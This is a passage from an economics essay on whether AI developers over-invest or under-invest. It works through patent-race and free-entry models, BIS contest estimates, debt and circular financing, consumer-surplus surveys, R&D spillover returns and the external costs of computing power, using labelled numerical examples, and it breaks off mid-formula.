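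Yoram Barzel showed in *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968) that a race can lead companies to introduce even a useful invention too early. Suppose an innovation costs 100 to introduce, the interest rate is 10 percent, and the yearly benefit grows by 5 percent a year as the market expands. Waiting another year saves 10 in interest but gives up that year's benefit, so a planner waits until the benefit reaches 10 a year. A company that waited that long would be beaten by a rival, which would itself fear being beaten by another. Someone therefore moves as soon as the innovation breaks even, when the benefit is only 5 a year. That is about 14 years before the planner's date, and moving so early eliminates the whole profit.

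This calculation assumes that the winner captures the entire benefit. If the winner captures only half, nobody breaks even until the benefit reaches 10 a year, which is when the planner would act. If the winner captures a quarter, everyone waits until the benefit reaches 20, and the innovation arrives 14 years late. A race for first place can therefore make up for weak rewards, and it brings innovation too early only when rewards are high.

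Moving early is expensive in AI because the equipment ages quickly. If servers last four years, a company that installs them a year before it can use them wastes a quarter of their life. Shortages give companies another reason to move early. The Bank for International Settlements, an umbrella group for the world's central banks, warns in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that scarce electricity, chips and grid equipment may amplify over-investment, as companies sign long contracts to lock in future capacity.

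### Patent races

The contest formula does not include timing. Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) adds it. In its model, companies pay for research at the start, and a company that pays more has a higher chance of success in every later month. The first to succeed gets a patent and the others get nothing. Even if the patent is worth exactly as much to its owner as the invention is to society, each company spends too much, because it counts its whole chance of winning as a gain even though a rival would sometimes have succeeded soon afterwards. Too many companies also join the race when they can enter freely.

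Loury found that each company spends less when it faces more rivals, because its upfront payment is more likely to be wasted. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde reversed this result in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980) by assuming that companies pay for research every month until one of them wins. A company that succeeds this month gives up its chance of succeeding later, but that chance is worth little when there are many rivals, because one of them will probably win first. Each company therefore spends more per month as the number of rivals grows.

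AI developers have both up-front and ongoing costs. A company that has built a data centre cannot recover the money when a rival releases a better model, as in Loury's version. Salaries and rented computing power are closer to the costs in Lee and Wilde's version, because a company can stop paying them when the race is over. A new rival might therefore discourage a developer from building data centres while pushing it to work its researchers harder.

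In *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980), Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz found that an industry can spend too much on research in total while making too little progress, because companies pay separately for the same improvements. For example, five companies might each spend 20 on making the same product cheaper to produce. The industry has spent 100, but each company has only the improvement that 20 can buy. A planner could spend 60 once and share the results with all five, giving each company a larger improvement for 40 less in total.

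In that example, cutting every company's research budget would save money but slow progress further. Sharing results would be better, although companies that expected to share everything would have less reason to pay for research.

### How many developers should there be?

N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986) that when companies sell the same product and each must pay a fixed cost to enter, too many tend to enter, because a newcomer takes some of its sales from existing companies.

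In the invented market below, the price is 12 minus the total quantity sold, production costs nothing, and entry costs 4. Each company chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' quantities as given.

| Companies | Price | Revenue of each company | Value to users and companies together, before entry costs | Value after entry costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 54 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 56 |
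| 3 | 3 | 9 | 67.5 | 55.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 69.1 | 53.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 70 | 50 |

Companies keep entering until there are five, when each earns just enough to cover its entry cost. Society would do best with two. The third company pays 4 to enter and earns 9, so it profits. But its entry takes 14 in revenue from the first two companies and gives users 8.5 in lower prices and extra use. The net effect on society is 9 − 4 − 14 + 8.5 = −0.5.

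The answer reverses if the third company's product is different enough to give some users an additional benefit of 2, which makes its entry worth +1.5. Mankiw and Whinston made this exception, noting that a market can have too few companies when products differ. The fixed cost of competing at the frontier of AI is very high, so near-copies of existing models are wasteful, but a developer whose model is better at medicine or another language may still be worth its entry cost.

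### Parallel projects as insurance

Research differs from the market in that table because it can fail. If two laboratories try to solve the same problem and both succeed, the second solution may be useless, but society benefits from having two attempts if one of them fails.

Suppose a solution is worth 100 to society, and each project to find it costs 10 and has an independent 40 percent chance of success. The first project adds 40 in expected value. The second matters only if the first fails, so it adds 60 percent of 40, or 24. The third adds 14.4 and the fourth 8.6, which is less than its cost. A planner would therefore pay for three projects.

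The number of companies that try depends on the reward. If those that succeed share a prize of the full 100, a ninth company can still expect 11 and will enter, so nine projects start, six too many. If the prize is only 30, because users or imitators get the rest, the first company expects 12, but a second would expect 9.6, too little to cover its costs. Only one project starts, two fewer than society needs.

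A second project provides insurance only if it can succeed when the first fails. If every laboratory uses the same method, all the projects succeed or fail together, so the first still adds 40 but the second adds nothing. Four companies would nevertheless enter for a shared prize of 100, and three of them would only duplicate the work of the other. Even when attempts are independent, a second one adds only 9 if each has a 90 percent chance of success, which is less than the 10 it costs.

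Several large training runs that use similar data and methods therefore protect less against failure than the same number of projects testing different ideas. They may still be useful, because a second supplier can keep prices down or take over if the first has an outage. By contrast, two identical data centres that serve different customers do twice the work of one.

### An estimate of over-investment

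In *The AI investment race* (2026), BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul uses contest theory to model spending on AI by companies that compete for a few dominant positions. Investment by the whole industry drives progress in the model, but only a handful of winners collect the rewards, according to The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust* (2026). Each company therefore has two reasons to invest: to help the industry grow and to increase its own share at the expense of the others.

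Rungcharoenkitkul calibrates the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. In a baseline the paper calls conservative, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. When demand is less elastic, meaning that customers increase their purchases less when prices fall, the ratio rises to about three. Extra capacity then lowers prices more, so the industry gains less new revenue and a larger share of each company's gain comes from its rivals.

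These figures depend on what counts as efficient. In the summary of *The AI investment race*, Rungcharoenkitkul compares investment with "the social returns from the technology". The BIS annual report uses results from the same contest model but plots a narrower measure, "net economic surplus", which is revenue minus capital spending and debt service. If the efficient amount in the estimate is the one that maximises this surplus, it is a joint-profit benchmark like Gan's, and the 1.5 figure would not show whether society would be better off if AI companies invested less.

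A variant of the contest with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Three developers build computing capacity at a cost of 1 per unit and sell all of it. The industry's revenue is 12√*X*, where *X* is total capacity, and each developer's share of revenue equals its share of capacity. This revenue formula implies that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 2 percent.

| Who chooses | Capacity and its cost | Revenue | Developers' profit | Users' gain beyond what they pay | Net value to society |
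| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers jointly | 36 | 72 | 36 | 72 | 108 |
| Three racing developers | 100 | 120 | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Planner | 144 | 144 | 0 | 144 | 144 |

The racing developers build 2.8 times as much as they would if they maximised their combined profit, but still less than a planner would choose. Competition reduces their combined profit by 16, while users gain 48 from it.

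When demand is less elastic, racing developers overshoot the amount that would maximize their joint profit by much more, but their shortfall from what the planner would build hardly changes. If a 1 percent price cut raises sales by 4 percent, they build 2.2 times the joint-profit amount. If it raises sales by only 1.25 percent, they build 5.1 times the joint-profit amount. In both cases, they build about 30 percent less than the planner would.

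The example favors racing by assuming that all the capacity ends up serving customers. If half of the 100 units went into training runs that duplicated each other, only 50 would reach users. The net value would fall from 140 to about 70, well below the 108 that the developers would have produced by agreeing on 36 units and using them all. The example also leaves out pollution, strain on the grid and the risk of catastrophe, any of which would lower the planner's 144. It is therefore not evidence that real AI companies are building too little.

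### When the boom disappoints

Rungcharoenkitkul also considers what happens if AI earns less than companies expect. The more capacity the industry builds, the more productive AI must be to pay for it. In the example above, suppose revenue and users' gains are both half as large as expected. With a capacity of 36, developers would break even and society would be 36 better off. With a capacity of 100, developers would lose 40 and users would gain 60, so society would be only 20 better off and the smaller capacity would now be the better choice.

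BIS models a similar disappointment, in which productivity falls by half and some of the financing unwinds. The industry's surplus shrinks as companies commit more capital, and it could turn negative. BIS compares the boom with earlier ones in canals, railways, electrification and the internet, all of which attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify and ended in recessions. People went on using many of the railways after the investors had lost their money, so an investment can have social value even when its commercial returns are poor. But AI chips age much faster than railway lines, so a crash would leave fewer useful assets behind.

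Debt can make a bust worse. When a borrower defaults, part of the lenders' loss is only a transfer to the owners, who no longer have to repay. Society loses when productive equipment stops working or passes to someone who can make less use of it. According to *The AI investment race*, AI hardware is so specialised that companies forced to sell it would get low prices, and the losses would grow with the amount of debt. One company's failure could also spread to others, especially in a concentrated network.

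Debt can also encourage bad investments before any bust. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns either 170 or 20 with equal chances. Its average return is 95, so it should not go ahead. If the owners put in 20 and borrow 80 without interest, they receive 90 when the project succeeds and nothing when it fails. On average they get back 45 for their 20, while the lenders get back 50 for their 80. Lenders who understood the risk would ask for a repayment of 140 if the project succeeded, and the owners would drop it.

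Lenders need good information to price risk in this way, and some financing arrangements make it hard to get. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a common one, in which a separate company borrows money to build a data centre. The cloud company that will use the building often owns only a minority stake, commits to a long lease and may provide guarantees. Its lease payments repay the lenders, but most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.

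In circular financing, a chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, and the developer promises to buy the investor's chips or computing power. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, found that 55.2 percent of incoming investment in AI firms from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI firms. The investor and the target also had a supply relationship in 16.1 percent of deals between AI firms, and these deals made up 46.4 percent of the value. Large deals were therefore much more likely to be circular than small ones.

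Frost and colleagues point out that such deals have ordinary business reasons. A developer secures essential chips or computing power, and a supplier may know more about a developer's prospects than a bank does. Cross-ownership may also reduce business stealing. A cloud company that owns 20 percent of a competing developer bears 20 percent of any profit the developer loses to it, so it has slightly less reason to take the developer's business.

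Rungcharoenkitkul finds that debt and circular deals on balance make the industry more fragile. Companies use them to commit early to get a head start, which makes a bust more likely. The Business Times quotes Rungcharoenkitkul as writing that "the competition that over-builds the boom is also what selects the fragile financing". A company that waited until it could pay from its own profits would risk arriving after rivals had taken the dominant positions.

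### What spending reveals about expected gains

Spending on this scale could also be a sign that companies expect AI to be extremely productive. Starting from this idea, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* how large a rise in productivity would make the investments of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle just worthwhile.

The five companies put $155 billion into capital projects in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so maintaining a stock of $620 billion takes $155 billion a year. Actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, including company and analyst forecasts for 2026 and the researchers' own estimates for 2027.

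In their model, the amount of capital companies want is proportional to productivity. If productivity is multiplied by *z*, companies expand their stock from 620 to 620*z* and then replace a quarter of it in each of the following three years. The bill for all this equals $2,452 billion when

*z* = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

Productivity in the AI sector must therefore rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level for the spending to break even. This would add 5 percentage points to US economic growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for up to two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50 percent chance, and the most favourable case adds 58 points. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes the 5-point case as the most useful for decisions, but says that even this case depends on strong assumptions about market power and how easily companies can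 adjust their investment.

The calculation starts from the assumption that companies' investments make sense and works out what the companies must believe. It therefore cannot show whether the investments do make sense, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. Managers may be too optimistic, as they were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and customers may not want so much AI.

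Managers with accurate beliefs could still be investing too much for society. In a market where each company earns exactly what its capital adds to total output, a profitable investment is also a valuable one. In a contest, a company's return can differ from what its investment adds to output. The three developers competing for a prize of 90 have correct beliefs, and each expects a profit of 10. Their last dollar of investment produces 77 cents of new output when *a* is 6 and $1.29 when *a* is 10, so their choice to invest it doesn't show that it produces a dollar's worth.

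Wachter and Wachter also discuss this problem, citing Dasgupta and Stiglitz on winner-take-all races. They accept that the five companies may be expecting market shares that add up to more than the whole market. As a check, they repeat the calculation for each company, assuming it expects to be the only survivor.

| Company | Capital spending in 2022 | Spending in 2024–2027, partly projected | Productivity multiple that justifies it |
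| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 |

The multiples are all high, which suggests that the overall result does not come from one unusual company. However, they are not corrected for business stealing. The calculation compares each company's spending with its own past, so a company that expects to take customers from the other four will have a high multiple even if AI becomes no more productive. Oracle's 6.1 is the highest partly because Oracle started with so little. If most of the five do not survive, as Wachter and Wachter note, less capital will remain in use and the economy will grow less than their estimates imply.

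The productivity gain that companies expect could also be larger than the estimated 2.7 times. Cautious managers may invest less than their expectations justify, and companies with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high.

If companies are investing 1.5 times the efficient amount, as in Rungcharoenkitkul's baseline, then about $1,635 billion of the $2,452 billion would be efficient. Using this smaller sum in Wachter and Wachter's formula lowers the productivity multiple from 2.7 to 1.9. If companies are investing three times the efficient amount, the multiple falls to 1.2. The same spending could therefore reflect an expected productivity gain of 170 percent or one of about 20 percent, depending on how much of it goes into taking profit from rivals. These figures are rough and only illustrative because the two models differ in many ways.

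## Benefits that AI developers do not capture

A developer can spend heavily to take profit from rivals and still do less than society would want, because much of the value of its work goes to users and other researchers who never pay for it. A race falls short when these gains (*u* and *k* in the accounting for one step) outweigh the profit taken from rivals and the harm done to others.

### How imitation shifts value to users

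Suppose a developer spends $200 million on an improvement that makes its model worth $30 a month more to each of a million users. The improvement lasts two years, until everyone moves to a newer generation, so it is worth $720 million in total. As long as no rival can match it, the developer charges an extra $20 a month and users keep the other $10. Once a rival catches up, price competition drives the extra charge to zero and users keep the full $30.

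| Months until a rival catches up | Developer's extra revenue | Users' gain | Developer's revenue minus cost | Value to society minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | $480 million | $240 million | +$280 million | +$520 million |
| 12 | $240 million | $480 million | +$40 million | +$520 million |
| 6 | $120 million | $600 million | −$80 million | +$520 million |
| 3 | $60 million | $660 million | −$140 million | +$520 million |

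The developer needs a lead of ten months to recover its cost. If it expects a shorter one, it skips the step and users get nothing. Imitation is good for users once the improvement exists, but the prospect of imitation can make the improvement unprofitable to develop. The table leaves out what the rival spends on catching up, and including it would lower the value to society.

Imitation can also encourage a developer to innovate. Suppose a developer could charge $20 a month for a new feature that would replace an older one it charges $15 for. The replacement brings in only $5 a month more if rivals cannot copy the old feature, but the full $20 if they have already copied it, because the old feature then earns nothing extra. A developer therefore has the most reason to make an improvement when rivals have copied its last one but will be slow to copy the next.

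The table assumes that the rival could not have caught up without the developer's work. If the rival would have made the same improvement independently three months later, the step gives users only three extra months, worth $90 million, and society loses $110 million. A three-month lag between two companies could occur in either case, so observers need to know how the second company caught up to tell which case applies.

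### Surveys of what users gain

Most people use AI assistants for free, so AI companies' revenue is a poor guide to what users gain. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and all similar tools for one month in exchange for money. Each person saw one hypothetical offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a demand curve to the answers and calculated the average payment users would need to give up the tools. Users who gave them up would also save any subscription fee, so this amount measures what access is worth beyond its price.

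| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the survey, after data cleaning | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average value of one month's access | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value of one month's access | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The yearly total is the average monthly value times the number of users times 12. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the same measure on its page *What is generative AI worth?*, where the latest estimate is $183 billion for July 2026.

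A small group accounts for much of this value. If every user valued access at the median, the total for March 2026 would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. About 12 percent of respondents refused even $500 to give up access. The calculation caps each valuation at $500, so these people contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. Their true valuations could be much higher, or they may have refused a hypothetical $500 that they would have accepted in cash.

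Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility and several other limits. Their respondents came from an online sample and may be keener on technology than most people. Access to AI for a year might also be worth more than 12 times as much as access for a month. The estimate leaves out company profits and wider effects such as digital addiction, lost expertise and changes in the pace of science.

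An article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated American users' surplus in 2024 at $97 billion. It put the US generative AI revenue of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google at roughly $7 billion. On those figures, the companies received about 7 percent of the combined total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their own later estimates with the research firm Gartner's forecast of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025. Using the July 2025 surplus, this gives a share of about 11 percent.

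Both shares are rough estimates. Revenue is larger than profit because companies must pay to run the models, so developers keep less than these percentages suggest. But the $14.2 billion excludes sales to businesses, and nearly half of the people surveyed used AI for work, so employers may already be paying for some of the value that workers report.

The survey results may also help explain why users keep so much of the value. People who used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude did not differ significantly in how highly they valued access to AI, and people who used several tools did not value it more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the average user may find the tools easy to substitute for one another. If so, a user could lose $124.50 a month in value without any of the tools but very little without any single one, which limits what each developer can charge.

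The surplus measures the total value of having AI tools rather than none, not the marginal value of the next improvement. Changes between surveys come a little closer to marginal value. Of the $56 billion increase from July 2025 to March 2026, about $31 billion comes from higher valuations at the original number of users, nearly $20 billion from growth in the number of users, and the remaining $5 billion from the interaction of the two. Better models may explain part of the $31 billion, but so may users' practice and habit.

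From March to July 2026, the average value users placed on AI fell slightly, and the total rose only because more people used it. Better models could still have benefited existing users if new users valued AI less and pulled the average down. To isolate the value of a model improvement, researchers would have to ask the same people how much they would need to be paid to go back to last year's model.

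### Falling prices and open-weight models

Falling prices are another sign of what users gain. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop.

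Multiplying today's use by the fall in price overstates what buyers gain. Suppose a company bought 100 million tokens at $20 per million and now buys 10 billion at $0.07 per million. It saves $1,993 on its original purchases. If all 10 billion tokens had been worth at least $20 per million to the company, it would have gained about $199,000. It did not buy the extra tokens at the old price, so they must have been worth less than that to the company. Its true gain is between the two figures.

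A lower price can come from lower costs or narrower profit margins. If the price of a million tokens falls from $20 to $4 while the cost of producing them falls from $10 to $2, users save $16. Lower costs account for $8 of this, which is a gain to society. The other $8 is a transfer from the developer, whose margin falls from $10 to $2.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, tend to lower AI developers' profit margins. Any company with suitable computers can sell access to one, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. In late 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models on its capabilities index.

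If a developer's lead lasted only three months, the developer in the first table would recover only $60 million of its $200 million. Companies that keep investing must expect to earn money in some other way. Customers may stay with a supplier they trust, and a model that matches the leader on tests may do worse at long or unusual tasks. A benchmark lag measures how soon others reach the same score. It does not measure how soon a developer loses its customers, or show whether the followers learned from the leader or found the same methods themselves.

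### How much innovators kept in the past

The AI figures cover only a few years, so economists look to other industries for a longer record. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) used productivity and profit data from 1948 to 2001 to estimate the share of gains from new technology that American businesses kept as extra profit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite his estimate as around 3 percent. For example, if a new process cuts the cost of a product from $100 to $90 and competition brings the price down to $90.30, producers keep 3 percent of the saving and buyers get the rest.

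This is an average over half a century of inventions, many of which were very cheap to make. It doesn't follow that another dollar spent on research would have brought society 33 times what it brought the company. A company might already have carried out all the research worth doing and still have kept only 3 percent of the value of its earlier work.

To find out whether companies do too little research, economists need to know the return on additional spending. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) estimated this return for American companies. They had to separate two effects, because one company's research may give other companies useful knowledge and may also take away their customers.

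They did so by measuring how close companies are in technology, based on the fields they patent in, and in products, based on the markets they sell in. A maker of medical scanners and a maker of game consoles might use similar chips without sharing any customers. If the scanner maker's research makes the console maker more productive, this is a knowledge spillover. If a company's research lowers a competitor's stock-market value, it is a sign of business stealing.

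They found an average social return of 55.0 percent and an average private return of 20.7 percent. An additional $100 of research raised the combined output of all companies by $55 a year, of which $20.70 counted as the gain of the company that paid. Spillovers were larger than business stealing, so companies had too little reason to do research.

Companies seem to do too little research overall, even after accounting for duplicated work. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998), Charles Jones and John Williams put a cautious estimate of the social return, about 30 percent, into a model of economic growth and found that the best level of research spending was at least two to four times the actual level. Their *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000) combined four effects in one model. Knowledge spillovers and the gains to users that companies don't capture lead companies to do too little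 research, while duplicated work and the profit that new products take from the ones they replace lead them to do too much. When Jones and Williams fitted the model to the American economy, research spending was still too low in most cases.

Their result depends on the relative size of the four effects across a whole economy. An industry where several companies train similar models to compete for a few dominant positions may have much more duplication than average. It may also have larger spillovers, if every company quickly learns from the others.

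### What an innovator is paid for

*Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, October 2026) re-examines the gap between social and private returns. It starts from the fact that most companies charge a *markup*, a price above the cost of making one more unit.

Suppose a company sells 100 units at $12 each, and each costs $10 to make. A 1 percent gain in productivity lets it make the same 100 units for $10 less. With the original workers and materials, it could instead make one more unit, worth $12 to buyers. But the company would have to lower its price to sell that unit. If it is already charging the most profitable price, the revenue it loses on the first 100 units cancels out the $2 margin on the new one. The improvement is therefore worth $12 to society and $10 to the company.

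The gap is wider if the buyers are themselves companies that add a markup. Okumura finds that, across American public companies in 2015, an innovation was worth on average 14 or 26 percent more to society than to the company that developed it, depending on how markups are measured. This gap exists even if nobody else learns anything from the innovation.

### Measuring rivals' lost business

Innovation also takes sales from rivals. Suppose a rival sells 100 units at $12 that cost $10 each to make, for a profit of $200. After another company innovates, the rival sells 90 units at $11.50 and earns $135. Of the $65 it loses, $45 goes to its remaining customers through the lower price. The other $20 is the margin on the ten units it no longer sells. This $20 is a cost to society because buyers valued each of those units at $2 more than the resources used to make it. In the accounting for one step,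 the $65 would go under *b* and the customers' $45 under *u*, leaving the same $20 cost.

Economists can usually observe only the fall in a rival's profit or market value, not this split. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen attributed half of the fall to lost output. In Okumura's model of the American economy, lost output makes up 76 percent of rivals' lost profit for the median innovation, weighted by the company's sales. The share varies too much between rivals for one percentage to be right for all of them.

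The workers and materials that a rival no longer uses can produce something elsewhere. Suppose $100 of labour moves from a company with a markup of 1.3 to one with a markup of 1.1. The labour used to make goods worth $130 and now makes goods worth $110, so society loses $20. If the labour moves in the other direction, society gains $20. Okumura calls this gain or loss the change in *allocative efficiency*. It tends to be negative when small companies innovate, since they usually charge lower markups than the large rivals whose business they take.

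### Why one economy gives both 6.24 and 2.62

Okumura then adds up these effects and compares the total gain to society with the innovating company's extra profit. The calculation includes Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen's estimates of knowledge spillovers.

| Method, for American public companies in 2015 | Social return for each $1 of private return |
| --- | --- |
| Welfare and profit, without knowledge spillovers | $1.14 |
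| Welfare and profit, with spillovers | $6.24 |
| Output, with spillovers, not counting rivals' lost output as a private gain | $5.01 |
| Output, with spillovers, counting rivals' lost output as a private gain | $2.62 |

The last row uses the method of Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, and its result is close to the ratio of their own estimates, 55.0 to 20.7. They count the output that a company takes from its rivals, valued at full price, as part of the company's private return. Their formula multiplies a rival's sales by half of the percentage fall in its market value. If a rival with sales of $1,200 and a profit of $200 loses 1 percent of its market value, the innovator's private return rises by $6, although the rival's yearly profit has fallen by only about $2.

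Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen's estimates put this addition at 92 cents for every dollar of output that the innovating company gains. That makes the private return 1.92 times as large and brings the ratio down from 5.01 to 2.62. Okumura's own model implies a much larger addition, $3.50 for every dollar, which would bring the ratio down to 1.11. Two smaller differences explain the gap between 5.01 and 6.24. The innovator's extra profit is slightly smaller than its extra output, which raises the ratio by a factor of 1.05. Counting the markups of companies further down the supply chain and the movement of resources between companies raises it by another factor of 1.19.

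The older estimates measure output and the 6.24 figure measures welfare, so Okumura does not claim that the older ones are wrong. But a company decides how much research to do based on its profit, which makes 6.24 the better guide to how far its decision may be from the best one for society.

Research also costs society more than the company pays for it. When a company uses workers and equipment for research, other companies have less of both, and the economy loses the markups on what they would have produced. Okumura puts the full cost of a dollar of research at $1.20. Without spillovers, which occur when others learn from a company's research, the social return per dollar would be below $1.20 for 80 percent of research spending, so most companies would be doing slightly too much. With spillovers included, the return is above $1.20 for 99.7 percent of the research by companies that generate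 them. The argument that companies do too little research therefore depends almost entirely on spillovers.

The ratio also depends on the model's simplifications. The model covers small improvements to existing products and leaves out how rivals change their own research in response. Different assumptions about competition and market boundaries give ratios between 5.39 and 6.92.

### The research wedge in GATE

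GATE is a computer model of the world economy in which people invest part of what they produce in chips and AI research. The investment lets AI do more kinds of work, which raises output and pays for further investment. A social planner makes all the decisions and aims to maximise consumption over time. Since the planner counts every benefit of research, including those a company would not capture, it invests more than real companies would.

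With its default settings, the model in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) predicts economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. Epoch AI therefore offers an optional setting, the "R&D wedge", that makes the planner underestimate what research achieves. Users can set it between 2 and 20. At the default value of 8, the planner treats $8 billion of research as if it were $1 billion.

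Additional research spending has strongly diminishing effects in the model. At the default setting for software, $1 billion produces about three quarters as much improvement as $8 billion. The planner at a wedge of 8 therefore still sees most of the benefit, so the wedge does not mean that social returns are eight times private returns. The planner does underestimate the benefit enough to invest less. The wedge affects how it values research on hardware and software, but not how it values buying more chips.

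The wedge is an assumption that users can vary, so a simulation that uses it cannot be evidence that AI companies invest too little. *GATE* has no competing companies, as its developers acknowledge, so it leaves out the business stealing that could make investment excessive. Its wedge can only reduce research below the planner's level. A user who wanted to represent a race with excessive investment would need a different model.

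### Whether the evidence applies to frontier AI

Spillovers matter so much in these estimates that AI research could be undersupplied even if its spillovers are unusually weak. If they are only a tenth as strong as in Okumura's calculation, a rough interpolation between 1.14 and 6.24 gives a social return of about $1.65 per dollar of private return, which is still more than the $1.20 that the research costs society.

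However, the cost may be much higher than $1.20. Few people have the skills for frontier AI research, so a developer that expands will partly hire from other laboratories and universities. Okumura notes that when the supply of researchers grows slowly, society gives up whatever those hired would otherwise have discovered. If an AI developer's research has a social return of $6.24 per dollar and it hires people whose previous work had the same return, society gains nothing from the move.

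Developers can also keep findings such as training methods secret for as long as their staff don't reveal them. The spillover estimates, by contrast, rely on patents, which disclose how an invention works. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show that at least one company tries to prevent spillovers.

None of these historical estimates subtracts the risk of a catastrophe, which was negligible in most of the industries they cover. Spillovers from ordinary research are large, but even a tiny increase in the risk of extinction would outweigh them. Suppose an additional $1 billion of AI research has the full social return of $6.24 billion and costs society $1.2 billion, a net gain of $5.04 billion. At $10 million per life, the value that American agencies use, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The research would therefore stop being worthwhile if it raised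 the chance that all of them die by about 1 in 670,000. With a social return of only $1.65 billion, the limit would be about 1 in 7.6 million.

The returns are also averages across many companies, and the most recent AI models may be far more or far less useful to other researchers than a typical invention from 2015. A company that trains a larger model with well-known methods, for instance, may teach other developers little beyond the fact that a larger model works better. A cheaper training method could save every developer money for years. Training larger models may take most of the computing power while better training methods produce most of the spillovers.

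AI companies may not respond to weak rewards as these theories assume, because their investors may expect to keep a larger share of the benefits than earlier innovators did. If companies spend $1 trillion and keep 11 percent of the benefits, AI must produce about $9 trillion in total benefits for them to break even. If they keep 3 percent, it must produce about $33 trillion. Investors who expect to keep half would need total benefits of only $2 trillion.

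Investors who overestimate the share of the value they will keep can still benefit society. Suppose a step costs 30 and is worth 100, of which the developer will keep 10. A developer with accurate expectations would not take the step, but one that expects to keep 40 would take it and lose 20, while society as a whole would gain 70. Overestimating its share would not by itself lead a developer to take a step worth less than its cost, because even a developer that expected to keep everything would not pay 30 for a step worth 25. But if it also expected to take 15 in profit from its rivals, it would expect to earn 40 and would pay for the step.

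## External costs of total computing power

When an AI developer buys more computing power, other people bear some of the costs. Households may help pay for the power lines a new data centre needs, and the centre's gas turbines may pollute a neighbouring county. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes growing concern that such costs fall on people whether or not they use AI. In the accounting for one step, these costs are *e*, which counts against the benefits that developers fail to capture. The size of *e* depends on the total computing power that all developers run, which no single developer controls.

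### The cost of one more unit

Suppose a developer runs *x* units of computing power out of an industry total of *X*. Each unit costs *c* for equipment and energy. The developer also loses *h* per unit to delays and outages, which get worse as *X* grows. Pollution and strain on public services cause harm *E* to people outside the industry, and *E* also grows with *X*.

When the developer adds a unit, it bears the delay cost of that unit and slightly more delay on the *x* units it already has. If *h*′ and *E*′ stand for the increases in *h* and *E* when the total grows by one unit, then

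Private marginal cost = *c* + *h* + *x* × *h*′

The other developers have *X* − *x* units between them, and each of those suffers the same extra delay. Adding this and the harm to outsiders gives

Social marginal cost = *c* + *h* + *X* × *h*′ + *E*′

Marginal external cost = (*X* − *x*) × *h*′ + *E*′

If all the developers merged, the new company would own all *X* units and count the whole of *X* × *h*′, but it would still ignore *E*′.

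For example, suppose four developers each run 25 units of computing power. Equipment and energy cost 10 per unit. Delay costs 2 per unit, and this per-unit cost rises by 0.02 with each unit added. The next unit causes 3 in harm to outsiders.

| Who counts the cost | Calculation | Cost of one more unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of the four developers | 10 + 2 + 25 × 0.02 | 12.5 |
| The four developers merged | 10 + 2 + 100 × 0.02 | 14 |
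| Society | 14 + 3 | 17 |

Each developer underestimates the cost by 4.5. A merger or an agreement among the four would correct 1.5 of that, but not the 3 that falls on outsiders.

The harm in the formula is the harm from the next unit, which can be very different from the average. If the total harm to outsiders is 0.015 × *X*², then 100 units do 150 of harm, or 1.5 each, but the next one adds about 3. The average can also overstate the harm from the next unit, for instance when new data centres run on cleaner power than old ones.

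### Dearer chips

Dearer chips are mostly a price effect, which a planner leaves out, but part of the cost is real. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing capacity. Training takes *T* of them, and other customers always spend 80 on the rest. Those customers get 100 − *T* units for their 80, so

Price = 80 / (100 − *T*)

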